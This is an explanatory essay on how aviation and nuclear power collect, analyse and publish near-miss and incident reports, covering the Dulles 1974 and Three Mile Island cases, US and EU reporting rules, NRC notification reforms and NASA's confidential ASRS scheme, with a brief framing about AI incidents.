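# Near-miss reporting in aviation and nuclear power: how confidential reports are made, used and published, and what this implies for AI incidents

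## Why industries collect reports of accidents that almost happened

Near-miss reporting means collecting accounts of events that could have caused serious harm but did not, so that other people can avoid repeating them. Civil aviation and nuclear power have done this on a large scale since the 1970s. In the United States, each industry built its best-known schemes after an accident in which a crew faced a more severe version of something another crew had already experienced. Some schemes promise confidentiality to the pilots or mechanics who report, some legally require reports and make them public, and some share information only among companies. Developers of advanced AI systems, and the governments that oversee them, now face the same choices.

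### The approach to Dulles, 1974

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington National Airport, diverted to nearby Dulles because of high crosswinds. *Boeing 727-231*, a case history by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, quotes the controller's instruction: "TWA 514, you're cleared for a VOR/DME approach to runway 12." The flight was then about 44 nautical miles from the airport, and the instruction included no altitude. The crew took it as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet, which is safe only close to the runway. The aircraft hit the west slope of Mount Weather, Virginia, at about 1,670 feet, and all 92 people aboard died.

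Six weeks earlier, another crew had made the same mistake at the same airport. They accepted a clearance for the runway 12 approach, descended to 1,800 feet about 25 miles out, and landed normally. They realised how early they had descended only when they reviewed the approach on the ground. The federal accident investigator's report, *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (NTSB, 1975), does not name the airline, but *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Hooey, 2021), a presentation by the director of NASA's reporting scheme, identifies it as United.

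They told their employer, United, which had started a safety programme that January that let pilots report any incident, with or without their names. The company promised not to punish them or volunteer identifying information to outsiders. Its staff contacted the FAA's control tower at Dulles and understood that controllers would in future withhold the clearance until a flight was about 30 miles out, and would watch it on radar when other duties allowed. They also went through the approach with several other United pilots, all of whom read the chart correctly. United therefore decided to make no recommendation to the FAA, and sent a notice only to its own crews.

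NASA's accounts differ on how far the information got. In the presentation *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, Hooey's predecessor Connell (2017) says it reached the FAA at the time, while Hooey mentions only the company. The NTSB's findings reconcile the two accounts. One FAA tower heard about the event, but the FAA had no formal system for pilots or controllers to report unsafe flight procedures near airports, so nothing required the tower to pass the information on or helped it do so.

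The FAA had also received earlier warnings. In 1967 the US Air Force questioned the FAA's procedures on who was responsible for keeping an aircraft clear of terrain during an approach. In July 1970 TWA, which later lost Flight 514, wrote that approach clearances without an altitude were potentially disastrous. The FAA replied that it was studying the problem, cautioned its controllers in an internal notice that December, and cancelled the notice the following June. At the hearing after the crash, FAA witnesses testified that they had not known pilots might misunderstand the phrase. The NTSB did not accept this and listed the FAA's failure to act as a contributing cause.

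United's notice might not have saved Flight 514 even if TWA's pilots had seen it, though the usual account implies that it would have. The notice told crews to review the other minimum altitudes before starting down. The TWA captain did notice one of these during the descent, a 3,400-foot minimum on a neighbouring leg of the chart, but after discussing it with his crew he again decided that 1,800 feet was allowed. However, the NTSB concluded that he believed a controller would not clear him without an altitude restriction unless it was safe to descend. The notice's first line contradicted that belief by warning that the words "cleared for approach" generally left the crew "on their own". A rule requiring controllers to state an altitude would have been more reliable, but only the FAA could make one.

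The crash prompted calls for terrain-warning equipment and for changes in how controllers talk to pilots, as well as for confidential reporting, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation. In 2025, the pilots' association AOPA credited the warning equipment and the changes in communication with much of the later improvement in safety.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

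In the nuclear case, more people knew about the problem, they knew for longer, and several of them wrote it down. On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio lost the water supply to a steam generator, the component that carries heat away from the reactor. Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, describes what happened in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. With less heat leaving, the reactor's cooling water grew hotter and expanded, pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water kept escaping.

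A misleading instrument reading made the event dangerous. The valve sits on top of the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling water. With the valve open, the water level in that tank rose even though the reactor as a whole was losing water. The operators relied on the level and cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island later found that the event had no serious consequences because the plant was running at only 9 percent power and the operators closed a second valve after about 20 minutes, which stopped the leak.

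The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), both investigated. One of the manufacturer's engineers wrote in an internal memo that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered, with possible damage to the fuel. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to repeat the error. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, independently analyzed the problem and sent the results to the manufacturer, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards. None of them told the companies running similar plants what their operators should do.

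On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open on another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They saw the water level in the pressurizer rising and cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak lasted more than two hours. The President's Commission estimated that the metal cladding failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods.

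The evidence that a lost warning mattered is stronger here than at Dulles. The Commission found that, even with the stuck valve, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone. That advice was in the Davis-Besse analyses, though operators who received it might still have acted wrongly. After a smaller incident in April 1978, one of the operating company's own control-room operators had also told superiors about problems with the control room, but the company changed nothing.

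### Accident, incident, near miss, precursor

An *accident* is an event that involves serious harm or damage. Each industry's law sets the exact threshold. An *incident* is a safety-relevant event less serious than an accident, though it may involve minor harm. A *near miss* is an incident that could have caused serious harm if one or a few circumstances had been different. A faulty gauge that a technician finds during a routine check may be an incident but not a near miss, if it never brought anyone close to harm.

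The United descent was a near miss on this definition, even though the crew noticed nothing and landed without trouble. They had flown at 1,800 feet in an area where, according to the NTSB, the ground rose almost to that height. Davis-Besse was also a near miss, and the circumstances that mattered there were the power level and the minutes that passed before somebody closed the second valve. Three Mile Island was an accident because the plant was seriously damaged, although little of the most worrying radioactive material escaped (13 to 17 curies of iodine, by the Commission's figures).

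In practice people use these words loosely. The NRC's 1979 staff memorandum *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse* uses "accident" in its subject line and "transient" in its text, while the President's Commission called the same event an "incident". The label matters when it has legal consequences. For example, according to Connell's summary of the FAA's rules, a pilot who reports a violation to NASA can escape a penalty unless the violation involved an accident.

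In nuclear practice, a *precursor* is an event that raised the calculated chance of reactor core damage above a set threshold, so an alarming experience in the control room is not enough to qualify. Aviation writers use the word more broadly, for almost any event that might come before a disaster. The mathematics for the nuclear calculation was available before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The federal Reactor Safety Study of 1974 had estimated that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks on which the NRC concentrated. The Commission observed that, on the study's figures, an accident like Three Mile Island was to be expected within the 400 or so reactor-years that American plants had already run.

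Two of the best warnings in these stories fit none of the four terms. TWA's 1970 letter was about an ambiguous phrase, and the Tennessee Valley engineer analysed a way a reactor could behave. Both described a hazard, a standing condition that might later cause an event. A scheme that accepts only reports of events would reject such warnings, but NASA's scheme also accepts reports of hazards.

### Why the near misses are worth having

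An investigator can often learn more from a near miss than from a crash, because the people involved can explain their actions. The NTSB had to infer from a cockpit recording what the captain of Flight 514 was thinking, whereas the United captain could explain that he had believed the clearance authorised an immediate descent. He had looked at the 1,800-foot figure on the chart's side view and overlooked the higher minimum for the leg he was flying. Connell adds in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that such reports also show how people notice that something is wrong and recover from it, information that accident files rarely contain.

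However, the reports are a poor basis for statistics. When reporting is voluntary, a rise in the number of reports may mean that danger has increased or only that people are more willing to report. Hooey quotes Charles Billings, who helped design the NASA system, as saying that it is useful for studying the narratives closely, not for counting events.

### What a report passes through

Every scheme has the same stages: an event, a report, its receipt, analysis, action and publication. Somebody must first recognise that an event has taken place, which the United crew did only on the ground. The report may be *mandatory* (required by law, with a defined trigger and a deadline) or *voluntary*. In 1974, American aircrews had to notify a ground station of faults in navigational or ground equipment. Two crews misread a clearance while the equipment was working, so no rule required them to report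 it.

A report may go to an employer, a regulator, a neutral body or an association of companies, and the type of recipient largely determines what it can find out next. The recipient of a *confidential* report knows, or can find out, who sent it but promises not to reveal the name. An *anonymous* report carries no name. United's programme allowed both. Anonymous reporting requires less trust, but it makes analysis harder because an analyst cannot telephone an unknown reporter to ask what the chart looked like or who else was in the room. Keeping a reporter's identity confidential does not require keeping the event secret. NASA's staff remove the names of people and companies and other identifying details (*de-identification*), then place the reports they have processed in a database that anyone can search.

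United made an understandable mistake at the analysis stage. Several of the crew's colleagues had read the chart correctly, so the error looked like one crew's lapse. The Air Force and TWA had told the FAA that the ambiguity was general, but United's staff were comparing a single event with how a handful of their own pilots had read the chart. An analyst with all three warnings would have had good reason to conclude otherwise. At Davis-Besse, the analysis was right several times, but the next step failed.

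Publishing a warning and fixing the problem are often different people's jobs. Only the FAA could change what controllers said, but any airline could have warned its pilots if someone had told it about the problem. The NASA scheme separates these jobs on purpose. Its staff send out warnings but, as Connell explains, don't monitor or demand corrective action, because taking sides might make people less willing to report.

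### Protecting a person and protecting a company

In some reporting schemes, confidentiality protects an individual from an employer or a regulator. A pilot who admits to misreading a chart may lose a licence or a job, and witnesses at the Flight 514 hearing said that people kept unsafe conditions to themselves for fear of punishment. They asked the FAA for a system that gave reporters immunity. The NASA system, which opened in 1976, grew out of that request, and the FAA promised not to use qualifying reports for disciplinary action. Connell distinguishes this kind of reporting from whistleblowing and from any system for holding people to account.

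Other schemes protect a company from the public and the courts. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry founded after Three Mile Island, shares operating experience among its members in confidence. If managers expect a frank account of their plant's failings to turn up in a lawsuit or a newspaper, they may write less frankly or not at all.

A scheme that protects a person's identity can remove the name and publish nearly everything else, so society mainly gives up the chance to punish. Keeping a company's failing secret may require withholding the substance of the report, and outsiders then cannot check whether anyone put the failing right. The two kinds of protection overlap somewhat, since NASA's staff remove company names as well as personal ones.

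Neither founding story quite fits the remedy that followed it. The United pilots did report, under a promise of no punishment, but their company did not pursue the matter. At Davis-Besse, engineers and officials wrote warnings, and immunity for control-room staff would not have got those warnings to Three Mile Island. The Commission said the manufacturer and the NRC "disregarded" them, which suggests inattention more than fear of the courts. The argument for shielding individuals therefore rests mostly on reports that people were too afraid to make. Evidence for shielding companies has to come from somewhere other than Three Mile Island.

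## Deciding which events must be reported, and how fast

Where the law requires a report, much depends on how the rule is worded. A pilot or control room operator must decide, often within hours, whether what just happened fits a text written years earlier.

### What airlines and pilots must report

In the United States, an aircraft's operator (usually the airline or the owner) must notify the NTSB immediately of any accident and of certain incidents listed in the federal regulation *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (eCFR). An accident is an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. Most of the listed incidents need not involve harm. They include a flight-control failure, a crew member too ill to fly, a fire in flight, the loss of more than half the cockpit displays, and an airliner landing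 on a taxiway or the wrong runway.

The same rule defines "incident" much more broadly, as anything short of an accident that affects or could affect the safety of operations, but operators must report only the events on the list. The United crew's early descent towards Dulles in 1974 would fit the definition but matches nothing on today's list, so United would still not have to tell the NTSB about it.

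The first notification is short, giving the aircraft's registration, the pilot's name, the time and position, and what happened. The operator must file a written report within 10 days of an accident, but after an incident only if the NTSB asks for one. The operator must also preserve flight, maintenance and voice recordings, which is one reason the first notification must be prompt. In 2010 the NTSB added six types of incident to the list, including engine failures that throw debris out anywhere except through the exhaust. Airlines already had to report engine failures to the FAA. In *NTSB Amends Reporting Requirements for Aircraft* (2010), the law firm Holland & Knight explains that late notification had deprived the NTSB of critical evidence, and warns operators not to assume that a report to the FAA also satisfies the NTSB.

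The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 requires individuals as well as companies to report. Pilots, maintenance engineers, air traffic controllers and certain airport staff must report listed events within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. They normally report to their employer, which has another 72 hours to inform the national aviation authority, so the authority may hear of an event six days after the pilot noticed it. The company must also analyse the event. If it finds an actual or potential safety risk, it sends the authority its preliminary results and any planned action within 30 days of the original report, and its final results normally within three months. The NTSB's rule sets no such timetable for incidents.

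The European list is in a separate regulation, 2015/1018, which groups events under flying, maintenance, air traffic control and running an airport. It is much longer than the American list and includes unsafe clearances and misinterpreted radio messages. The United descent would probably have qualified, but only once the crew had noticed their mistake. People can report anything not on the list to a voluntary scheme, and the regulation protects those who report honest mistakes by either route.

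### First example: two aircraft too close together

Controllers near a busy American airport must usually keep aircraft at least three nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Suppose a controller turns one of two airliners too late, and they pass two miles apart at the same height. Both are on instrument flight plans, which means they are flying under air traffic control's direction. Their courses are diverging, so the onboard collision-avoidance equipment gives no instruction to climb or descend.

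Neither airline has to report the event to the NTSB. The NTSB's list of reportable events does not include loss of separation as such, although the FAA requires its own controllers to report such events internally. In Europe, the controller would have to report an infringement of the separation minimum within 72 hours, and the controller's employer would pass the report on.

Suppose two aircraft are on converging courses and the collision-avoidance equipment orders one crew to climb. That crew's airline must notify the NTSB immediately if the aircraft was on an instrument flight plan and obeying the order was "necessary to avert a substantial risk of collision". The order is an objective starting point, but someone at the airline still has to judge whether the aircraft would have come dangerously close without the climb. If the airline decides that the order was overcautious, it doesn't have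 to notify the NTSB. In Europe, the crew would report the order in either case.

The American rule also omits some near-collisions in the air. If two pilots see each other at the last moment and swerve, and neither aircraft's equipment issued an instruction to evade, the event matches no item on the list. This can happen when one aircraft is a glider without a transponder, the radio device that the equipment relies on to detect other traffic. On a runway, however, an airline must report an incursion (an aircraft or vehicle in the wrong place on the runway) if anyone had to act at once to avoid a collision, whether or not an alarm sounded.

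### What nuclear plants must report

An American nuclear plant reports in two steps, first by telephone within hours and then in writing within 60 days. The company that holds the operating licence must do both. eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* sets the deadlines for the call to the NRC's operations centre. If the plant declares an emergency, it calls the state or local authorities first and the NRC immediately afterwards, at most an hour after the declaration. For other events the deadline depends on the type:

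- **One hour:** the operators deliberately departed from the plant's technical specifications, the operating limits in its licence, as the rules allow them to do in an emergency.
- **Four hours:** the plant started a shutdown that its technical specifications require, the emergency cooling system discharged water into the reactor's cooling system or should have done so, the protection system shut down a running reactor, or the company plans a news release about a safety matter.
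- **Eight hours:** the plant's main safety barriers are seriously degraded, the plant is in a significantly less safe condition that its safety analysis does not cover, certain safety systems started in response to a genuine signal, or a problem could have prevented a safety system from doing its job. Taking a contaminated person to hospital and losing a major part of the plant's emergency communications also belong here.

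Hardly any of these triggers depend on harm. Several depend on a safety system starting up, which is a convenient sign of a near miss because the plant's instruments record it and nobody has to estimate how bad the event might have become. The emergency cooling item includes the words "should have", so it also covers the more worrying case in which the system was needed but did not start.

The "could have prevented" item goes further, because it applies even if nothing has happened. It covers any event or condition that could have stopped the plant from shutting down the reactor, removing its remaining heat, containing radioactive material or limiting the consequences of an accident. A design error that an engineer finds on paper can qualify. The rule makes one large exception for the failure of a single component when a duplicate in the same system was working and available.

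The written report is the Licensee Event Report, which the NRC publishes. eCFR's *Licensee event report system* requires it within 60 days of discovery, for events up to three years old. Its triggers overlap with those for the telephone call but are wider in places. They include most breaches of the technical specifications, and cases where a single cause disabled equipment in more than one safety system. The report must describe the event clearly enough for someone who knows nuclear plants but not this particular one. It must give the cause of each failure if known, the manufacturer and model of each failed component, what other equipment could have done the same job, the planned corrective action, and any similar events the company knows of at the same plant.

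### Second example: the backup pump that does not start

Suppose a reactor has two identical emergency cooling pumps, either of which can cool it alone. In a routine test, one fails to start. The technical specifications allow the plant to keep running with one working pump for 72 hours. What the company must report depends on what its engineers find next.

| What the engineers find | Telephone call to the NRC | Licensee Event Report |
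|---|---|---|
| The other pump works, and the crew repairs the failed one in time | None | None |
| The repair takes too long, so the plant has to shut down | Within 4 hours of starting the shutdown | Within 60 days |
| The pump had been broken for three weeks, but the other was available throughout | None | Within 60 days |
| The pump had been broken for three weeks, and the other was out for maintenance on one of those days but works now | None | Within 60 days |
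| Neither pump works | Within 8 hours | Within 60 days |

In the fourth row, the plant had no working emergency pump of this kind for a whole day, yet it does not have to telephone the NRC. The eight-hour rule covers only problems that could have prevented a safety function "at the time of discovery", and by then one pump was available. The rule for the written report does not contain those words. This difference makes sense if the call is meant to let the NRC respond to a present danger and the report is meant to let others learn from a past one.

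If the engineers cannot establish when the pump failed, they may have no grounds for saying that the plant broke its 72-hour limit, and the event would then belong in the first row rather than the third.

Most of the unreported information is in the first row. One failed pump with a working duplicate is a minor problem at one plant. If the same model fails at ten plants in a year, the duplicates at all ten are less reliable than their owners think, but these rules don't require any of the plants to report to the NRC. Someone has to pool the records to see the pattern, and the industry does some of this through its own confidential exchange.

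### The NRC's plan to require fewer calls

The NRC adopted its first rule of this kind in February 1980, eleven months after the Three Mile Island accident, and it required plants to call within an hour about 12 types of event. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*, three later revisions dropped several categories and gave plants more time to report others. The last, *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000), was meant to reduce the burden of reporting events with little or no safety significance.

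In 2018 the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, asked the NRC to abolish all calls except those for declared emergencies. The NRC agreed to consider the idea in *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021). The staff's proposal, which Furstenau presented to the commissioners in *Proposed Rule* (2024), would keep five of the 11 triggers and drop six: emergency cooling discharges, the starting of other safety systems, the "could have prevented" item, news releases, contaminated people taken to hospital, and the loss of emergency communications.

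The first three would generally still lead to a Licensee Event Report, so the NRC would learn of them in writing within 60 days instead of by telephone within hours. The other three have no direct equivalent in the rule for written reports. Furstenau acknowledged that headquarters and the public would learn of some events later, but argued that routine inspections and the written reports would keep the NRC well enough informed.

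One staff member formally dissented, arguing that the change conflicted with the NRC's principle of openness and would shift work onto the inspectors stationed at plants, something the commissioners had ruled out. Another suggested keeping the three equipment-related triggers but allowing more than eight hours for the calls. NRC staff had warned in a paper on reducing the reporting burden that dropping some notifications could unacceptably weaken the agency's awareness of significant events.

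The financial case for the change is weak. The NRC analysis estimated that the industry would save a net $4.0 million or so in operating costs over 1,431 reactor-years, before discounting. That is about $2,800 per reactor per year, which is trivial for a nuclear plant. The analysis also assumed that the change would not affect accident risk or improvements in knowledge, so it assigned no value to hearing about a problem early. A better argument, which the analysis mentions, is that writing a notification distracts people who are still dealing with the event, but a longer deadline would also solve that problem.

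The triggers have not yet changed for existing plants. In June 2026, the NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2024 Commission Papers* still listed no decision on the proposal. By then the NRC had merged it into a larger revision under Executive Order 14300, President Trump's 2025 order to reform the agency (NRC, *Rulemaking Activities Planned*, 2026). On 11 September 2026, the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight that would apply to both existing and new plants (Hale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). Judging by its subject and date, this appears to be the merged rule, though the final text may not keep the 2024 list of cuts. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 31 March 2027 as the expected date of the final merged rule.

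In March 2026, the NRC published Part 53, a separate licensing route for new reactors that took effect the same year. Plants licensed under Part 53 will follow a parallel set of reporting triggers, because it has its own section on calls to the NRC. CustomsMobile's *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants* reproduces that section.

### Lists, harm thresholds and judgement

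A reporting rule, including one for AI incidents, can define which events must be reported by naming specific events, setting a level of harm, or having someone judge how dangerous the event was. The aviation and nuclear rules use all three methods, sometimes within one sentence.

A fixed list of reportable events is the easiest to apply. A crew knows whether it landed on a taxiway, and an inspector can check. But a list leaves out any event its drafters didn't think of. Airlines did not have to report collision-avoidance orders to the NTSB until the 2010 revision, long after airliners began carrying the equipment. Lists can also include events that once seemed alarming but turn out to be routine. The NRC has used its revisions since 1980 partly to remove such events, which suggests that over-reporting is a real problem, but one that a regulator can correct afterwards. Omissions are harder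 to correct because the regulator receives no reports that would reveal them.

Reporting thresholds based on harm are useful for accidents but poor at catching near misses, because whether harm occurs is often a matter of luck. The NTSB's rule, for example, counts property damage above $25,000, and the NRC's counts an airborne release that averages more than 20 times the permitted concentration over an hour. Harm thresholds can also be slow to apply. One test of serious injury in the aviation rule is a hospital stay of more than 48 hours, so when no other test applies, the operator may not know for two days whether it has had an accident. The exclusions can also be odd, since damage to a wingtip or the landing gear does not count as "substantial", however close the aircraft came to something worse.

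Phrases such as "could have prevented" and "substantial risk of collision" can cover events that the drafters did not foresee. But they leave the company to decide whether it has to report an event, usually when it knows least about it. Some companies call first and withdraw the report later. The NRC analysis mentions these retractions and concludes that allowing more time to avoid them would save very little. A regulator that wants early warnings should probably accept a fair number of false alarms.

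Companies and regulators also disagree about what the words mean. The NRC's guidance on its two reporting rules is now in its third revision. The agency issued a supplement in 2014 on what counts as a major loss of emergency capability, and drafted another in 2024 on when a plant is in a "degraded" or "unanalyzed" condition. Those phrases had been in use for decades by then. Guidance helps, but it gradually turns a rule that relies on judgement back into a list of events.

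Delay in making the judgement may be the most dangerous failure, because a deadline that starts at the decision does not limit how long the decision takes. The accident at Three Mile Island began at about 4 a.m., but the plant did not declare a site emergency until shortly before 7. Today's one-hour limit would still start at the declaration, so the NRC separately requires plants to be able to recognise and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the first indications. The European 72-hour limit has a similar weakness, because it starts when a person becomes aware of the event.

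The NRC avoids much of this trouble by requiring a report when a safety system activates. It is clear whether a reactor's protection system shut the reactor down, and the time is recorded. This works only where engineers have built a system to detect the danger. In 1974, for example, the United aircraft had no instrument designed to detect a misunderstood clearance.

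## Sending a report to a neutral body: the NASA system

When no instrument records a mistake, other people usually hear about it only if the person who made it tells them. In spring 1975, five months after the crash of TWA Flight 514, the FAA asked pilots and controllers to report their mistakes, and hardly any did. A year later it handed the collection of reports to NASA, and hundreds began to arrive.

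### Why pilots would not write to the FAA

The FAA's policy circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975) waived disciplinary action against everyone involved in a violation if one of them reported it within five days. The waiver did not cover accidents, crimes, reckless flying, gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

But the form went to an FAA office in Washington, and the reporter's name and signature were on the same sheet as the account of what happened. Above them was a box to tick for anonymity "to the extent permitted by law". In effect, pilots who reported their own mistakes had to send a signed report to the agency that could suspend their licences, and trust its staff to ignore the name.

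Connell, the former director of the NASA scheme, recalls in AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality* that the FAA had received no reports after six months. But Eisenbraun (1980) writes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a legal history of the scheme's early years, that reports increased about tenfold under NASA, which implies that the FAA received at least a few.

Pilots feared punishment, but they also doubted that the FAA would use their reports honestly. In the 1960s and early 1970s, the FAA had run a study of near-collisions with the help of aviation groups, which came to believe that it had manipulated or left out the data they supplied. The FAA also employs the country's air traffic controllers and writes their procedures, so many reports would criticize the FAA itself, and a promise of immunity did not remove that conflict of interest.

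The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, told the FAA that a reporting system would need someone other than the FAA to receive the reports. NASA was a natural alternative because it had no power to punish anyone. Researchers at its Ames Research Center in California were already studying human error in flying and wanted the data. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA funds it, and a committee from the aviation industry and government advises NASA on running it.

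Before recommending the scheme to their members, the main aviation organisations obtained two more changes. The database would not identify airlines, or the make and model of aircraft. ASRS received 1,464 reports in its first quarter (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*).

The FAA offered much the same waiver in 1975 and 1976, so the change in who received the reports probably explains a good part of the difference. The comparison is imperfect because most aviation organisations had opposed the first programme but told their members to use the second. However, they changed their minds largely because NASA was running it.

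### Following one report

Suppose a private pilot mistakes one reservoir for another and flies two miles into the controlled airspace around a busy airport without contacting the controllers. A controller turns an airliner out of the way. Nobody is hurt, and the pilot learns of the mistake over the radio.

That evening the pilot fills in the NASA form, online or on paper. There are separate versions for controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators. The identification strip at the top has space for the reporter's name, address and telephone numbers, and the date and type of event. The pilot writes an account of what happened underneath the strip.

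NASA's staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. They send reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and reports of accidents to the NTSB, with the reporter's name still attached, and inform the FAA in both cases. ASRS staff cannot lawfully withhold such information, according to *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, which Reynard wrote in the 1990s while he directed the scheme. They tell the reporter what has happened to the report.

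Two analysts then read the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which has data to the end of 2023. They classify it and decide how much more work it deserves. If the controller and the airliner's crew have also sent reports, the staff combine them all into one record. NASA describes the staff, broadly correctly, as highly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, though student pilots from San Jose State University were doing some of the initial screening when Connell retired in 2018. At that time, all 28 staff, full- and part-time, worked for a contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton.

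An analyst may telephone the pilot to ask, for example, which chart the pilot was using and what made the two reservoirs look alike. In 1979 about 16 percent of reports needed such a call, and the analysts reached about 70 percent of those reporters. They may not telephone anyone else to check the story, so an ASRS report contains only the account given by the people who chose to write. Reynard explains that the analysts' mandate forbids such checks and that they have no resources to investigate.

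Once the analysts have no more questions, NASA stamps the strip with the date and sends it back to the pilot. NASA keeps no copy of the strip, so it serves as the pilot's proof of having filed. The staff also de-identify the story, often replacing airport names with "ZZZ". Finally, NASA destroys the original report, both paper and electronic.

A report that arrives as confidential ends up anonymous. NASA keeps the reporter's name long enough to ask questions, and afterwards has no name to leak or hand over to a court. The FAA stated in 2021 that NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality. But if a similar event a month later raises a new question, nobody can call the pilot back.

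### What comes out

If the report describes a hazard that can be fixed, such as a chart on which the airspace boundary is hard to see, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. It issues an Alert Bulletin for urgent matters and a For Your Information notice for the rest. Neither obliges the recipient to act. NASA also discusses some of these matters with the FAA in a monthly teleconference. After one notice in 2023, Los Angeles airport replied that its pavement markings met the standards, but that it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway.

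An early case at Las Vegas shows why one office should receive everyone's reports. A controller told a pilot flying on a moonless night that he could descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot became worried about the terrain and had to ask at least three times for the minimum safe altitude, which was 4,800 feet. He reported this to NASA, which already had a report of another pilot sent into the same area at the same height. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures. The danger was much like the one at Dulles in 1974, but this time both pilots' reports went to the same office.

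NASA also reprints reports in *CALLBACK*, a free monthly newsletter published since 1979. In the June 2026 issue, *Expect the Unexpected*, a private pilot describes accelerating for take-off at a quiet airfield and seeing a white pickup truck on the runway ahead. The pilot had no room to stop, so lifted off over the truck. An airport employee had allowed the driver onto the runway to look for a hubcap. A note at the end reminds readers that NASA does not verify the reports.

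Most reports never appear in public. The analysts select some for full analysis and use a standard vocabulary to code the event, what contributed to it and what stopped it from becoming an accident. A second person checks the coding, and the record goes into the searchable online database. According to Connell, about 7 percent of reports reach the database. For the others, NASA keeps a broad classification of the event.

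This selection is a weakness because the analysts have to make it before they can see a pattern. Reynard wrote that his staff could not say what a "trivial" report was, since reports that looked trivial alone sometimes pointed to a serious problem when read together. Broad categories preserve some of that information, but nobody can search for details the analysts did not code. Limited funding is probably part of the reason for the selection. Connell said in 2018 that the scheme's funding had been flat since 1997, while the number of reports broke records every year.

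### What the pilot gains by reporting

The pilot in the example has two protections of different strength. Reynard uses the legal terms "use immunity" for a ban on using the report against someone and "transactional immunity" for avoiding the penalty altogether.

A binding regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using a report sent to NASA, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action, unless the information concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA has also promised not to ask NASA for reports. It can still act on what it learns from other sources, and in this case the controller saw the whole event on radar.

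The waiver of the penalty matters in exactly that situation. The current terms are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), also known as Advisory Circular 00-46F, which the FAA lists as active. The FAA will impose neither a fine nor a licence suspension if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate".
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or lead to action by the FAA that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
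- The FAA has not found the person in violation of aviation law in any enforcement action covering the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

The last condition would have helped the United crew of 1974, who realised what they had done only after landing. This waiver doesn't cover air traffic controllers because they have a separate FAA programme.

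Suppose the FAA would normally suspend the pilot's licence for 30 days. If the pilot produces the stamped strip, the FAA drops the suspension. It can still record a finding that the pilot broke the rules, and that finding rules out another waiver for five years. Filing a report does not itself rule out a waiver, even if the pilot files one every month. In *FAA v. Merrell*, a U.S. Court of Appeals case, a pilot had climbed on an instruction meant for another aircraft. The FAA acknowledged his timely report at the outset but still pursued the violation.

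The waiver is only a policy, and the FAA notes in the circular that the contents do not have the force of law. The agency could therefore tighten the terms without amending a regulation, and in 1979 it tried to abolish the waiver.

### How the waiver became narrower

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976), the circular that moved the reports to NASA, still protected everyone involved in an incident if anyone had reported it. The FAA had 45 days from an incident to ask NASA whether anyone had reported it. NASA therefore kept a record of each incident's date, time, place and type for that period, but not of the reporter's name.

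In March 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, announced that he would end the waiver but keep the reports confidential. He said that in 1976 and 1977 the waiver had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots, while the FAA had completed 324. At least one airline was giving its pilots blank forms and telling them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also thought the FAA would lose little if the scheme collapsed, because it already knew about most of the problems being reported.

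Pilots, controllers and aircraft owners all objected, and a congressional subcommittee held hearings. Its chairman, John Burton, pointed out that 28 percent of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA within the 45 days. Bond had never proposed to let the FAA see the reports, but some opponents thought he had. The president of the pilots' union warned that nobody would give details if the FAA could then build a case on them. That so many people misread Bond suggests that they didn't trust the agency much.

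The two sides compromised. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1979) limited the waiver to inadvertent violations by the person who filed, and only if that person had no earlier finding of a violation. The reporter now had to prove that the report existed. As a useful side effect, NASA no longer needed to keep a record for the FAA to query. The FAA also wrote the ban on using reports for enforcement into its regulations.

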